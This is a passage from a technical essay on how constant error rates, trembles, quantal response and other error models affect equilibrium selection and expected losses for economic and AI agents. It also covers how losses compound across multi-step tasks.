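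Adjusting can also make things worse. Suppose two firms can place a joint order. Each gets 10 if both join, a firm that joins alone gets 0, and a firm that orders separately gets 9.5 whatever the other does. Both joining is a perfect equilibrium because joining is the best response when trembles are rare enough, which here means that the other firm joins more than 95% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the other firm joins at most 90% of the time, so each firm would rather order separately.

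If both firms still intend to join, they get 18.1 together on average. If both adjust and intend to order separately, they get 17.3, because a firm that then joins by mistake is usually alone. Adjustment therefore raises the expected welfare loss, measured from the best possible total of 20, from 1.9 to 2.7, so a calculation that leaves it out can understate the loss.

The joint order also shows that a perfect equilibrium can be a bad guide for someone who faces real error rates. *Games of Perfect Information* (1981) raises an early objection along these lines, arguing that people with enough at stake don't treat the rationality of others as absolutely dependable. Someone who wants a safety margin against other people's mistakes needs to know how likely those mistakes are, and a perfect equilibrium doesn't provide that probability because it is defined by letting the error rate go to zero.

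Perfection is more useful as a test of equilibria, which requires no measurement. In *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents*, Collet, Fraigniaud and Penna (2016) use it to design procedures for computers in a network. In their example, two computers must choose different colours from red, green and blue, much as two radio transmitters need different frequencies. If they choose the same colour, they try again, and each extra round multiplies their payoffs by a factor δ below 1. Choosing green and blue gives each computer a payoff of 2 − δ, while choosing red and either other colour gives each only δ^k, where k can be any positive whole number.

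Suppose both computers play red for k rounds and then choose between green and blue at random. The random phase is worth 1 to each computer when it starts, so it is worth δ^k in the first round. A computer that deviates in the first round by playing green or blue also gets δ^k. Neither computer gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and k can be arbitrarily large.

However, starting with red is weakly dominated. It is no better than choosing randomly between green and blue from the start, and it is worse if the other computer might not play red. A small chance of trembling therefore eliminates the slow equilibrium. In the perfect equilibria, the computers finish within r rounds with probability at least 1 − 1/2^r, which is about 97% for five rounds. A designer can use this result without knowing how often the computers err, but someone estimating the losses from a shopping agent's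 mistakes has to measure the error rate ε.

### Does an ε-greedy learner find perfect equilibria?

Many learning programs are designed to make some errors. An ε-greedy learner estimates each action's value and takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it explores by picking at random among all actions. With two actions and ε = 0.2, it takes the action with the lower estimate a tenth of the time. Garrido-Merchán claims that such a learner implicitly aims at trembling-hand perfection.

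This is broadly right in the game with three equilibria. Suppose two learners with an exploration rate of 0.2 currently favour (a, c). They land on (a, d) in 9% of rounds, and each time the row player's estimate of a's payoff falls. Since b always yields 1, the row player soon comes to favour b. With an exploration rate of 0.02, (a, d) occurs in about 1% of rounds. If the learners reduce their exploration to zero too quickly, (a, d) may never occur, and they may stay at (a, c).

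The claim is too strong as a general statement. In a summary table, Garrido-Merchán himself classes the link between perfection and robustness to noisy execution as a structural analogy, his term for a resemblance that fails under some conditions, and not as an identity or a theorem. One problem is that a learner with a fixed ε responds to the mistakes that actually occur, so two learners with an exploration rate of 0.2 would abandon the joint order even though joining is a perfect equilibrium.

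The "ε-greedy Nash equilibrium" in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) fits such learners better. In this equilibrium, every player explores at the same fixed rate, and none could do better by switching to another strategy that explores at that rate. The paper abbreviates it as ε-NE, but ε here is the probability of exploring, whereas in an ε-Nash equilibrium it is a limit on how much a player could gain by switching strategies. The paper's algorithm converges if players can reach an ε-greedy Nash equilibrium from any combination of strategies through a finite series of best responses.

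Not every game has this property. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. This equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect because both players already use every action. But as Garrido-Merchán notes, a greedy learner cycles forever instead of settling there.

Even when learners converge, they can take too long for the result to matter. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies two programs that set prices in a market where the cheaper seller serves all the customers. Each program learns from its own profits and has no memory of past prices. Without exploration, the two can keep charging the same high price forever. When they explore with a constant probability, the only long-run outcome in the limit as that probability goes to zero is the Nash equilibrium,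 in which both charge the lowest price. Since this is the game's only equilibrium, the theorem shows that exploration leads to it, but not that exploration favours perfect equilibria over others.

In simulations, the time to convergence grew faster than exponentially as the programs put more weight on future profits. Xu and Zhao attribute the delay to exploration. When a program tries a low, unprofitable price, it overestimates that price's value, which undoes some of what it had learned. The programs' progress therefore resembles a random walk. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one program from exploring unprofitable prices, the market reached the equilibrium in a manageable time. So the kind of mistakes the programs make can matter as much as the number, and the long-run result is of little use for predicting the prices customers would pay in the meantime.

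Exploration that continues after learning ends is closer to the constant-error model. *Decoding trust* (2023) treats this exploration as trembling hands in a simulation where two players learn whether to trust each other. Averaged over 50 runs, trust fell steadily as the exploration rate ε rose. Trust was therefore lower at ε = 0.1 than near zero, and a vanishing tremble describes only the result near zero.

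### Which trembles to allow

A perfect equilibrium needs to survive only one sequence of trembles, and the theorist chooses the sequence. Roger Myerson objected in 1978 that this lets irrelevant actions affect the result. To see how, add a third column, e, to the original game. Both players get the amount shown:

| | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The column player does worse with e than with c or d in either row, so it would never choose e deliberately. But adding e makes (a, c) perfect. Suppose the column player intends c and trembles with probability 0.1, equally often towards d and e. The row player then gets 0.85 from a and 0.80 from b, and also prefers a at any smaller error probability. The equilibrium (b, c) remains perfect, because the theorist can instead assume that trembles towards d are more than twice as likely as trembles towards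 e.

Myerson's solution, proper equilibrium, restricts the trembles. If one mistake lowers a player's payoff more than another, its probability may be at most ε times the other's, where ε is a ratio that goes to zero. Here e always gives the column player a lower payoff than d, so trembles to e must be far rarer, and only (b, c) is proper. Garrido-Merchán points out that ε-greedy exploration doesn't follow this pattern, since it is as likely to pick a disastrous action as a slightly inferior one. Rules that choose better actions more often, such as quantal response, come closer to it.

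Whether the proper equilibrium is also better for welfare depends on the mistakes that players really make. With ε = 0.1 for both players in the larger game, the expected welfare losses are:

| How the column player errs | Loss when intending (a, c) | Loss when intending (b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards d | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Equally towards d and e | 0.31 | 0.39 |

If the column player's mistakes reduce their own payoff only slightly, (b, c) is far better, but if all their mistakes are equally likely, the proper equilibrium has the larger loss. Someone who knows only that ε is 0.1 can't tell which of the two pairs to recommend.

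The exact form of the trembles may matter less than these examples suggest. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) instead perturbs games by changing the payoffs slightly and adding a small chance that a player is of a type that behaves in a fixed way. For all but exceptional payoffs, this selects the same equilibria as Selten's perfection in the normal form. The original game with three equilibria is an exception because it depends on exact ties. The equivalence also concerns only small perturbations, so it doesn't help with an error rate of 10%.

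A related objection concerns models of long-run behaviour in large populations, where economists call the mistakes mutations. Suppose 100 firms face the joint-order problem. In each period, every firm switches to whichever plan does better against the current population, but errs with probability ε. If all the firms join, six simultaneous mistakes reduce the share that joins to 94%, which is enough to make the rest switch to ordering separately. If all order separately, it takes 96 simultaneous mistakes to make joining the better plan. These events have probabilities roughly proportional to ε^6 and ε^96. When ε is small, the firms therefore spend almost all their time ordering separately, although they would all earn more by joining.

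Ordering separately is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to do either (9.5 against 5). Kandori and colleagues and, separately, Young developed models of this kind in 1993, and their prediction depends on a constant mutation rate. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, let the rate vary with the state of the population. Suppose firms err with probability ε when ordering separately is the better plan, but only with probability ε^20 when joining is. Both rates still go to zero as ε does. Six simultaneous mistakes among firms that are joining then have a probability of about ε^120, which is smaller than the ε^96 for the switch from ordering separately to joining, so in the long run the firms join.

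Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that, for any long-run pattern that could persist if nobody made mistakes, some choice of small, varying mutation rates brings long-run behaviour close to that pattern. We therefore can't predict long-run behaviour just by assuming that mistakes are rare. We also need to know how their frequency differs between situations.

The main reply is that mutation rates don't vary arbitrarily. In 1998 van Damme and Weibull proposed a model in which players decide how careful to be, weighing the payoff they would lose through mistakes against the cost of avoiding them. A firm that joins by mistake when all the others order separately loses 9.5, while a firm that orders separately by mistake when all the others join loses only 0.5. Firms are therefore more careful when all order separately, which makes this risk-dominant equilibrium even harder to leave and restores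 the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from the players' attention to payoff losses, not from the cost of being careful.

Norman's *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* extends a standard theorem about long-run selection to mutation rates that vary by state. This variation can change the most likely route from one state to another, and so affect which equilibrium prevails and how long it takes to reach it.

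Van Damme and Weibull's reply preserves the prediction by dropping the assumption of a constant error rate. It therefore doesn't apply to a model in which agents err equally often at every decision, and such a model can predict the long-run outcome only if real agents behave that way. The bound ε × D on a single decision requires only an upper limit on the error rate, so it holds whether or not the rate is constant.

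## Bounded rationality: what a fixed error rate captures and leaves out

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, argued in 1955 that people lack the knowledge and computing power to compare every option and consequence, so they look for an option that is good enough. Economists call this bounded rationality. A constant error rate measures how often such an agent fails to choose the best option, but not the reasons for those failures.

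Suppose the firm's purchasing agent reads the three glove quotes in random order and accepts the first one worth at least 7. It never picks Cedar, which is worth 0, but it picks Birch whenever Birch's quote comes before Alder's. It errs half the time and loses 2 per error, for an expected loss of 1.0. An agent that errs only one time in ten, but always picks Cedar when it does, has the same expected loss. Sorting the quotes from highest to lowest value would eliminate the first agent's errors but might not reduce the second's.

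One response is to measure the value lost to errors instead of their frequency. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for programs that learn by trial and error. For each action taken, they subtract its true value from that of the best action, and they add up these differences over a run. They trace the gap between the loss in use and the loss in training to changes in the environment and the limits of what the program learned. In experiments with two small simulated worlds, changes in the environment increased the gap.

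### Constant errors in experimental economics

Economists adopted constant error rates because real choices never fit a theory exactly. Suppose people choose twice between a safe and a risky lottery. Under expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, some pairs of choices require a person to prefer the safe lottery both times or the risky one both times. If people made no errors, a single person who switched would refute the theory. If each choice goes wrong independently with probability 0.2, then 16% of people should switch from safe to risky and 16% from risky to safe, whatever share of them truly prefer safe lotteries. If 30% switch in one direction and 5% in the other, a constant error rate can't explain the difference.

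Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, applied this reasoning to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. For each theory, they found the parameter values that made the observed pattern of answers most probable, then weighed the fit against the theory's complexity. Four theories did well, from simple expected value to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains and losses. Expected utility fitted well when both lotteries in a pair had the same possible outcomes, and poorly otherwise. Harless and Camerer suggested that the method might also help test refinements of Nash equilibrium.

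In this work, ε reflects whatever the theory fails to predict. An answer counts as an error only relative to the preferences the theory attributes to the person, so a poor theory produces a high ε even if people make no mistakes.

In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) compared the constant error rate with the main alternative, "white noise". Under white noise, a person compares the values of two lotteries but misjudges the difference by a random amount, so mistakes are more common when the values are close. The data came from 80 people who answered the same 100 questions on two days, knowing that they would play out one of their choices for money. For each person, Carbone and Hey fitted nine theories of preference with each kind of error.

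Fitting the constant-error model only requires counting mispredicted answers. The best version of a theory is the one that mispredicts the fewest answers, and the best estimate of ε is the share of answers it mispredicts. Every mistake counts equally, whether it costs a cent or the whole prize.

The error model that fitted best varied from person to person. For one subject, all nine theories fitted better with a constant error rate than any of them did with white noise. For another, eight of the nine best-fitting combinations of theory and error model used white noise. The constant rate did somewhat better overall, but Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one error model for all subjects would be seriously misleading. They also suspected that people's mistakes depend on how they reach their decisions, in which case one can't choose the error model separately from the theory of preference.

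*A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) used two samples of 46 people, each of whom faced 90 choices between pairs of lotteries. The best-fitting model combined a theory in which people distort probabilities, preferences that vary randomly from one choice to the next, and a small chance of a tremble. Trembles became rarer as people gained experience, so the error rate wasn't constant over time.

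The tremble is needed to explain why people sometimes choose dominated options, which are no better than the alternative in any respect and worse in at least one. Someone whose taste for risk varies may prefer a safe lottery one day and a risky one the next, but no taste for risk makes a dominated lottery attractive. A model with only random preferences therefore gives such a choice a probability of zero. In experiments of this kind, people do make it, at most a few times in a hundred when the dominance is obvious. White noise predicts such choices too often whenever the dominated lottery is only slightly worse.

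Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, adapted standard statistical tests to check whether a data set contains trembles. They define a tremble as a decision made completely at random, so with two options, a 2% tremble rate under their definition is a 1% error probability as defined here.

### Quantal response

In game theory, the main rival to the constant rate is quantal response, in which better actions are likelier but no action is certain. The most common version is the logit rule. If v(a) is the value of action a, the agent takes it with probability

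P(a) = exp(λ v(a)) / Σ exp(λ v(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions. The precision λ says how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it almost always picks the best action.

For the glove order, with values of 10, 8 and 0 and λ = 1, the agent picks Birch with probability 0.12 and Cedar with probability 0.00004. Its expected loss is 0.24. An agent with the same total error rate that splits its errors evenly between Birch and Cedar would lose 0.72 on average. The logit rule specifies how errors are distributed, which the constant-error model leaves open, but λ depends on the unit of payoff. Writing the same values in dollars instead of hundreds of dollars would divide λ by 100, whereas ε would stay the same.

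McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended the rule to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player follows such a rule and correctly anticipates that the others do too. They proved that an equilibrium exists and that, under the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. They also fitted the model to data from a range of experiments.

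In the joint-order problem, joining pays only if the other firm errs less than 5% of the time. The firms' mistakes can reinforce each other in such an equilibrium. Under the logit rule, a firm that expects the other to err expects to gain less from joining and so errs more often, which in turn reduces the other's gain from joining. The firms can sustain joint ordering only if λ is at least about 11.5, and at that point each already joins 99.1% of the time. Joint ordering would survive error rates between 1% and 5% in the constant-error model but not under the logit rule.

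*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) applies the rule to games with several moves by giving each decision to a separate agent of the player, as Selten did. The predictions then depend on how one divides a choice into steps. If three options are equally good, a player who chooses among them all at once takes the first option a third of the time, but a player who first decides whether to take it, and then chooses between the other two, takes it half the time. The constant-error model also depends on this division, because each extra step adds another chance to tremble.

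Quantal response can be too flexible to test. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that it can fit any behaviour in any game written as a table of payoffs, unless one adds further assumptions about the errors. Fixing the logit form and keeping one λ across several games can make it testable. The constant-error model is easier to refute. If an agent is claimed to err with probability at most 0.1 but errs in 30 of 100 independent decisions, the claim is almost certainly false.

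Language models pick each word by a formula like the logit rule, with the model's scores for possible words in place of payoffs and a setting called temperature in place of 1/λ. But a word with a high score need not name an action with a high payoff, so the similarity doesn't show that a model's purchases or bids follow quantal response. Temperature does affect reliability. Guo and colleagues report that in the coalition experiment, the chance that an agent repeated its answer fell from 0.86 to 0.51 when temperature was raised from 0 to 1.

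### How losses grow with the stakes

Take a choice between two options whose values differ by a gap G. An agent with a fixed error probability loses εG on average, which grows without limit as G grows. A logit agent picks the worse option with probability 1/(1 + exp(λG)), so its expected loss is

L = G / (1 + exp(λG)).

The expected loss at first rises with the gap, because each mistake does more harm. It then falls, because the probability of a mistake shrinks proportionally faster than the gap grows. To find the peak, write x = λG. The loss is x/(1 + eˣ) divided by λ, and its derivative is zero when (x − 1)eˣ = 1. This gives x ≈ 1.28, where the loss reaches its maximum of about 0.278/λ.

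The table compares ε = 0.1 with λ = 1. The last column adds lapses to the logit rule, as in the combined models. The agent ignores the values and picks at random 2% of the time.

| Gap G | Loss with ε = 0.1 | Logit: chance of error | Logit: loss | Logit with 2% lapses: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.475 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.269 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
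| 5 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.00 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.20 |

The logit agent loses nearly three times as much as the fixed-rate agent at a gap of 1, but about a fifteenth as much at a gap of 5. Their losses are equal at a gap of about 2.2, where both err 10% of the time. Someone who estimates ε from low-stakes tests of a logit agent will therefore overestimate its losses when the stakes are high, and someone who uses high-stakes tests will underestimate its losses on small decisions.

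The last column matters most for welfare. A lapse rate of 2% is too small to notice at a gap of 1, but it causes practically all of the loss at a gap of 20. Beyond that, the loss grows in proportion to the stakes. For mistakes with very high stakes, knowing whether the error rate falls all the way to zero is more important than knowing λ. Finding out takes many high-stakes trials. An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have an error probability of almost 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

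The logit ceiling also rises with the number of options, because the probabilities of many unlikely mistakes add up. With two equally bad wrong options the highest possible loss is 0.46/λ, and with a hundred it is 2.6/λ. The ceiling for an agent with a fixed error rate is ε × D, however many options there are.

Guo and colleagues link their ε, a payoff amount, to quantal response by setting λ = 1/ε, which gives about 6.7 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for Llama-3. They call the resulting 73% rate of correct choices at a gap of ε consistent with their definition. But the definition rules out errors at larger gaps, whereas under the formulas above the logit agent still errs 12% of the time at a gap of 2ε. Its error rate doesn't fall to 1% until the gap reaches about 4.6ε, or 0.69 for GPT-4.

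The two versions also imply different losses. In a choice between two groups, an agent that meets the definition with ε = 0.15 could lose up to 0.15 on average, if the gap between the groups is exactly 0.15 and it always chooses the worse one. The logit agent could lose at most 0.278 × 0.15 = 0.042 on average. So setting λ = 1/ε doesn't make the two models equivalent, because the first agent never makes large mistakes but may always make small ones, while the logit agent sometimes makes both.

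Researchers also use quantal response to prove that a user does well despite making mistakes. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a person who consults several AI models, none of which fully shares the person's aims, and then chooses an action by the logit rule. In one example, a doctor's AI advisers each favour a different drug company. The doctor does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned adviser if two conditions hold: some weighted combination of the advisers' aims comes close to the doctor's own, and a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the doctor roughly what each treatment is worth. In this model the human makes the errors, and the advisers take them into account when choosing how to behave.

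### Short foresight, costly care and guesswork

Quantal response makes errors less likely as the payoff gap grows, but like a fixed error rate, it doesn't model what causes them. For example, an agent that can look only a few steps ahead errs every time the important consequences lie further off.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. An agent that considers only the current round defects at once and gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. An agent that considers the current round and the next cooperates, because cooperating now and defecting next round totals 8, while defecting now totals at most 6. It makes the same choice each round until the last, when it defects.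 It gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, the most anyone can get from this partner, so one more round of foresight removes the error completely.

The short-sighted agent loses 18 points but makes only one mistake in ten decisions, since defecting is the best reply once the partner has begun to defect. An agent that otherwise plays optimally but trembles with probability 0.1 in each round also makes one mistake on average. It earns 24.6 points and loses only 7.4, because its first mistake usually comes later and sometimes it makes none.

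Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that short-sighted agents eventually play an equilibrium of the single round if they learn to predict the others' next moves and choose the best reply for the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so agents that ignore the future end up defecting even when they predict well.

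A different explanation is that precision takes effort, and agents spend that effort where it pays. Flynn and Sastry (2021), in *Strategic Mistakes*, model people and firms that know the state of the world, such as the interest rate, but find it hard to identify the right action. Each chooses a probability for every action, weighing its expected payoff against a cost that rises as the choice becomes more precise. If the cost of giving an action probability p is φ(p), the best trade-off between actions a and b satisfies

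v(a) − v(b) = φ′(p(a)) − φ′(p(b)),

provided the agent takes both with some positive probability. Here φ′ is the extra cost of a little more probability. A cost based on entropy, a standard measure of randomness, gives exactly the logit rule. Other costs give other patterns. Suppose φ(p) = p², and there are two options. The agent then errs 25% of the time at a gap of 1 and never at a gap of 2 or more, because avoiding the mistake altogether is worth the effort.

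Flynn and Sastry assume that φ′ always rises with p, so no such cost function produces a constant error rate, because a larger gap on the left requires a larger difference in probability on the right, until the errors disappear. Van Damme and Weibull expect more care where mistakes do more harm for the same reason, and the result resembles Myerson's requirement for proper equilibrium. A constant rate is more plausible if someone fixes the effort in advance. A firm that gives its agent the same computing time for a stapler purchase as for a factory lease has removed one way the agent could be more careful with the lease.

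In Kang's main proposal, by contrast, errors come from uncertainty about other players. Kang argues that language models behave more as if they picked one hypothesis about the opponent, with a probability equal to their confidence in it, and chose a best response to that hypothesis alone. Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response. It differs from maximising expected payoff, which would require the models to weigh all their beliefs.

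Suppose an agent earns a point by matching its opponent's move, left or right. The opponent plays left either 75% or 25% of the time, and at first the agent thinks the two types equally likely. Each left it sees triples the odds that the opponent is the 75% type, and each right divides them by three. Once lefts outnumber rights by two, the odds are 9 to 1. An agent that used all its information would now always play left, but the sampling agent still picks the less likely type, and so plays right, 10% of the time. When lefts lead by four, the odds are 81 to 1 and the error rate is 1.2%.

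Kang's bound on the loss has a simple form. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives its hypotheses probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then by its own beliefs it loses at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which is the chance that two independent draws would produce different hypotheses. At odds of 9 to 1 this is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Errors therefore fade as evidence accumulates, and they don't occur at all when every remaining hypothesis calls for the same reply. Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves the error rate unchanged, so in this one respect a sampling agent resembles the constant-error model more than quantal response.

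The long-run result assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true strategy. If they don't, the agent may become confident in a wrong hypothesis and keep making the same mistake. The result also excludes some games without a stable pair of fixed moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, and doesn't establish how long the early mistakes last. In the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model played five repeated games against copies of itself. For the sampling agents, the model chose a label for its opponent from a short list, and the procedure then simulated several replies and selected the best. The results matched Kang's predictions, but the experiments tested this procedure, not whether a language model makes mistakes in the same way without it.

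| Account | When errors are common | Effect of multiplying all payoffs by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error | Equally often at every decision | None |
| Quantal response | When the options are close in value | Far fewer errors |
| Limited lookahead | When the important consequences lie beyond the horizon | None |
| Costly control | When a mistake costs less than avoiding it | Fewer errors, perhaps none |
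| Posterior sampling | When the agent is unsure about others and it affects the best reply | None |

### The constant rate as an upper bound

A defender of the constant rate can accept all of these accounts, because the bound L ≤ ε × D requires only that the error probability never exceed ε, whether the errors come from short foresight, saved effort or a wrong guess about an opponent. An agent that errs 10% of the time on close choices and almost never on important ones satisfies the bound with ε = 0.1, although 0.1 describes its behaviour poorly.

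An ε high enough to cover every decision can make the bound too loose to be useful. A logit agent choosing between two options errs almost half the time when their values are nearly equal, however large λ is, so the smallest ε that covers every decision is 0.5. With D = 10, the bound is 5, while the agent's true expected loss at λ = 5 is never more than 0.056.

One can do better by ignoring cheap mistakes. Choose a threshold g, and let ε now be the highest probability of a mistake that costs more than g. All other choices cost at most g, so

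L ≤ g + ε × D.

For the same logit agent, a threshold of g = 0.8 gives ε = 0.018 and a bound of 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98. This bound is still far above the true loss, but it is a fifth of the earlier one and doesn't assume the logit rule. To calculate it, an experimenter must record the loss from each mistake as well as the number of mistakes.

An average error rate is easier to measure than a maximum, but it supports a weaker guarantee. Suppose an agent errs 2% of the time on easy decisions and 60% of the time on hard ones, and one decision in ten is hard. Its average error rate is 7.8%. With D = 10, its average loss over this mix is at most 0.78, but its average loss on hard decisions could be as high as 6. If half of its decisions become hard, the average error rate rises to 31% and the bound on the average loss rises to 3.1, even though the agent's error rate on each kind of decision hasn't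 changed.

An upper limit on ε is enough to bound losses, but not to predict what other agents will do. In the joint-order problem, a firm that knows only that the other errs at most 10% of the time can't tell whether to join, because it should join if the true rate is 2% but order separately if it is 8%.

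## Bounding the loss of one agent over many decisions

An agent that restocks a warehouse or updates a database makes many decisions in a row, and a mistake in an early decision can spoil later ones. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth 1 point each, and the agent errs with probability ε = 0.01 at every step. If each error loses only that step's point, the agent loses 1 point on average. If the first error loses that step's point and all later points, the agent loses about 37 on average. A bound on the total loss must therefore account for the harm one error can do to later steps.

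### From one decision to many

The standard tool is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Here it compares an agent that errs with one that always acts optimally, over T decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a short proof for tasks of fixed length:

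1. Imagine a series of hybrid agents. Hybrid t acts like the erring agent for the first t decisions and optimally after that. Hybrid 0 is the optimal agent, and hybrid T is the erring agent.
2. The total loss is the value of hybrid 0 minus the value of hybrid T. This equals the sum of the differences between neighbouring hybrids, because everything in between cancels.
3. Hybrids t − 1 and t act alike for the first t − 1 decisions, so they reach the same situations with the same probabilities. They differ only at decision t, and both act optimally afterwards. The difference between them is therefore the loss at that one decision, averaged over the situations that the erring agent reaches.

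Adding up the T differences gives

total loss = Σ E[v(a*) − v(a)],

where the sum runs over the decisions and E is the average over the erring agent's runs. Here the value v of an action assumes that the agent makes no more mistakes afterwards. If it does make more, they appear as separate terms in the sum. The quantity that Qian and colleagues use to measure irrationality is this same sum, so it equals the agent's total loss.

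The lemma breaks down the 7.4 points that a trembling agent loses in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, where the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. A tremble loses 18 points in round 1 but only 2 in round 9. Once the partner has begun to defect, a tremble loses 1 point. With ε = 0.1, the partner is still cooperating in round t with probability 0.9^(t − 1). When the losses are weighted by ε and these probabilities, trembles before the partner starts defecting account for 7.05 of the lost points and later trembles for 0.35.

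A modeller who assumed that the partner was still cooperating in every round would calculate a loss of 9.2 instead of 7.4. The mistake matters less when trembles are rare, and with ε = 0.01 the two figures are 0.92 and 0.90. Kakade and Langford prove a general bound for a policy that, at each step, takes its action from a second policy with a fixed probability. One can estimate the loss from the situations the agent would meet if it never used the second policy, and the true loss exceeds this estimate by at most a term that shrinks roughly with the square of that probability.

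Their version of the lemma applies to an endless sequence of decisions. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the lemma in this setting to bound the losses of teams of language-model agents.

### Errors the agent can repair and errors it can't

Each term in the sum is zero when the agent acts optimally and at most D when it errs, where D is again the largest loss that any available action could cause. If the probability of an error is at most ε at every decision, then

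total loss ≤ ε × T × D.

This bound grows in proportion to the length of the task, provided D doesn't grow too. Ross and colleagues point out that D stays constant if an agent that acts optimally after a mistake recovers within a few steps. For example, if each mistake halts the work for five steps, D is 5 and the agent loses at most 5 of the 100 points on average.

When nobody can repair an error, D depends on how much of the task remains. An error at the first step forfeits all T points, an error at the second forfeits T − 1, and so on down to 1. The bound becomes

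total loss ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which is 50.5 for T = 100 and ε = 0.01. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the bound. To keep it at 1 point in a task of 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about two in a million, compared with one in a thousand if each error costs only 1 point.

The exact loss is smaller. The agent earns the point for step t only if it has made no error up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99 to the power t. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives 62.8 points, so the loss is 37.2. The bound is higher because it also counts errors after the first, which lose no further points. For tasks of more than 199 steps, the bound exceeds the total reward and is useless. However long the task is, the agent earns less than 99 points on average.

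Most real tasks lie between these extremes, because someone eventually notices the mistake. Suppose a supervisor checks the work after every b steps and corrects any mistakes with no added loss. Each block of b steps is then a separate short task, and the bound for the whole task is εT(b + 1)/2.

| Checks (T = 100, ε = 0.01) | Expected loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
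| After every 10 steps | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| None | 37.2 | 50.5 |

Ten checks thus prevent about six-sevenths of the loss, although the agent errs as often as before.

The bounds hold even if errors are not independent, although the exact figures assume that they are. Suppose the agent misunderstands the task in 1% of its runs and gets every step wrong in those runs, but makes no errors in the others. Its error probability at each step is still 0.01, but it loses only 1 point on average, even without checks. An agent that makes exactly one error in every run, at a random step, loses the full 50.5 points on average. Clustered errors do less harm on average here because only the first error in a run adds to the loss.

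Sometimes the whole reward depends on the final result, as when one wrong entry invalidates a tax return. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes that if a program errs with probability q at each step, and any error makes the final result wrong, its chance of failure after K steps is 1 − (1 − q)^K. With q = 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 63%. To succeed nine times in ten over 100 steps, the program needs an error probability of about 0.001, and about a tenth of that for a task ten times as long. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, calls this kind of independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

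### Errors in unfamiliar situations

Quadratic growth is best known from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Their ε is the program's average error rate in the situations that the expert meets. If the program can lose at most 1 point per step, its loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε points. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100 points, which is the most the program can lose over the whole task.

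This is about twice the earlier bound because an average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall. A program that always errs at the first of 100 steps and never again has an average error rate of 1%, but it can lose everything. After a mistake, the program may also find itself in situations the expert never demonstrated and err in all of them. The constant-error model rules out both problems by assuming that ε applies to every decision in every situation. An error rate measured only along an expert's path therefore isn't enough to justify the bound εTD.

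Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's 2006 example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. For instance, the program might track whether a light is on while people press the switch. If it is given the correct previous state each time, it errs at 1% of steps. If it relies on its own previous answer instead, one error makes all later answers wrong until a second error reverses the first. On average, about 29 of its answers over 100 steps are then wrong.

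Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the program act, ask the expert what the program should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. Training then targets the error rate in those situations, so the bound εTD applies. In their tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier approaches.

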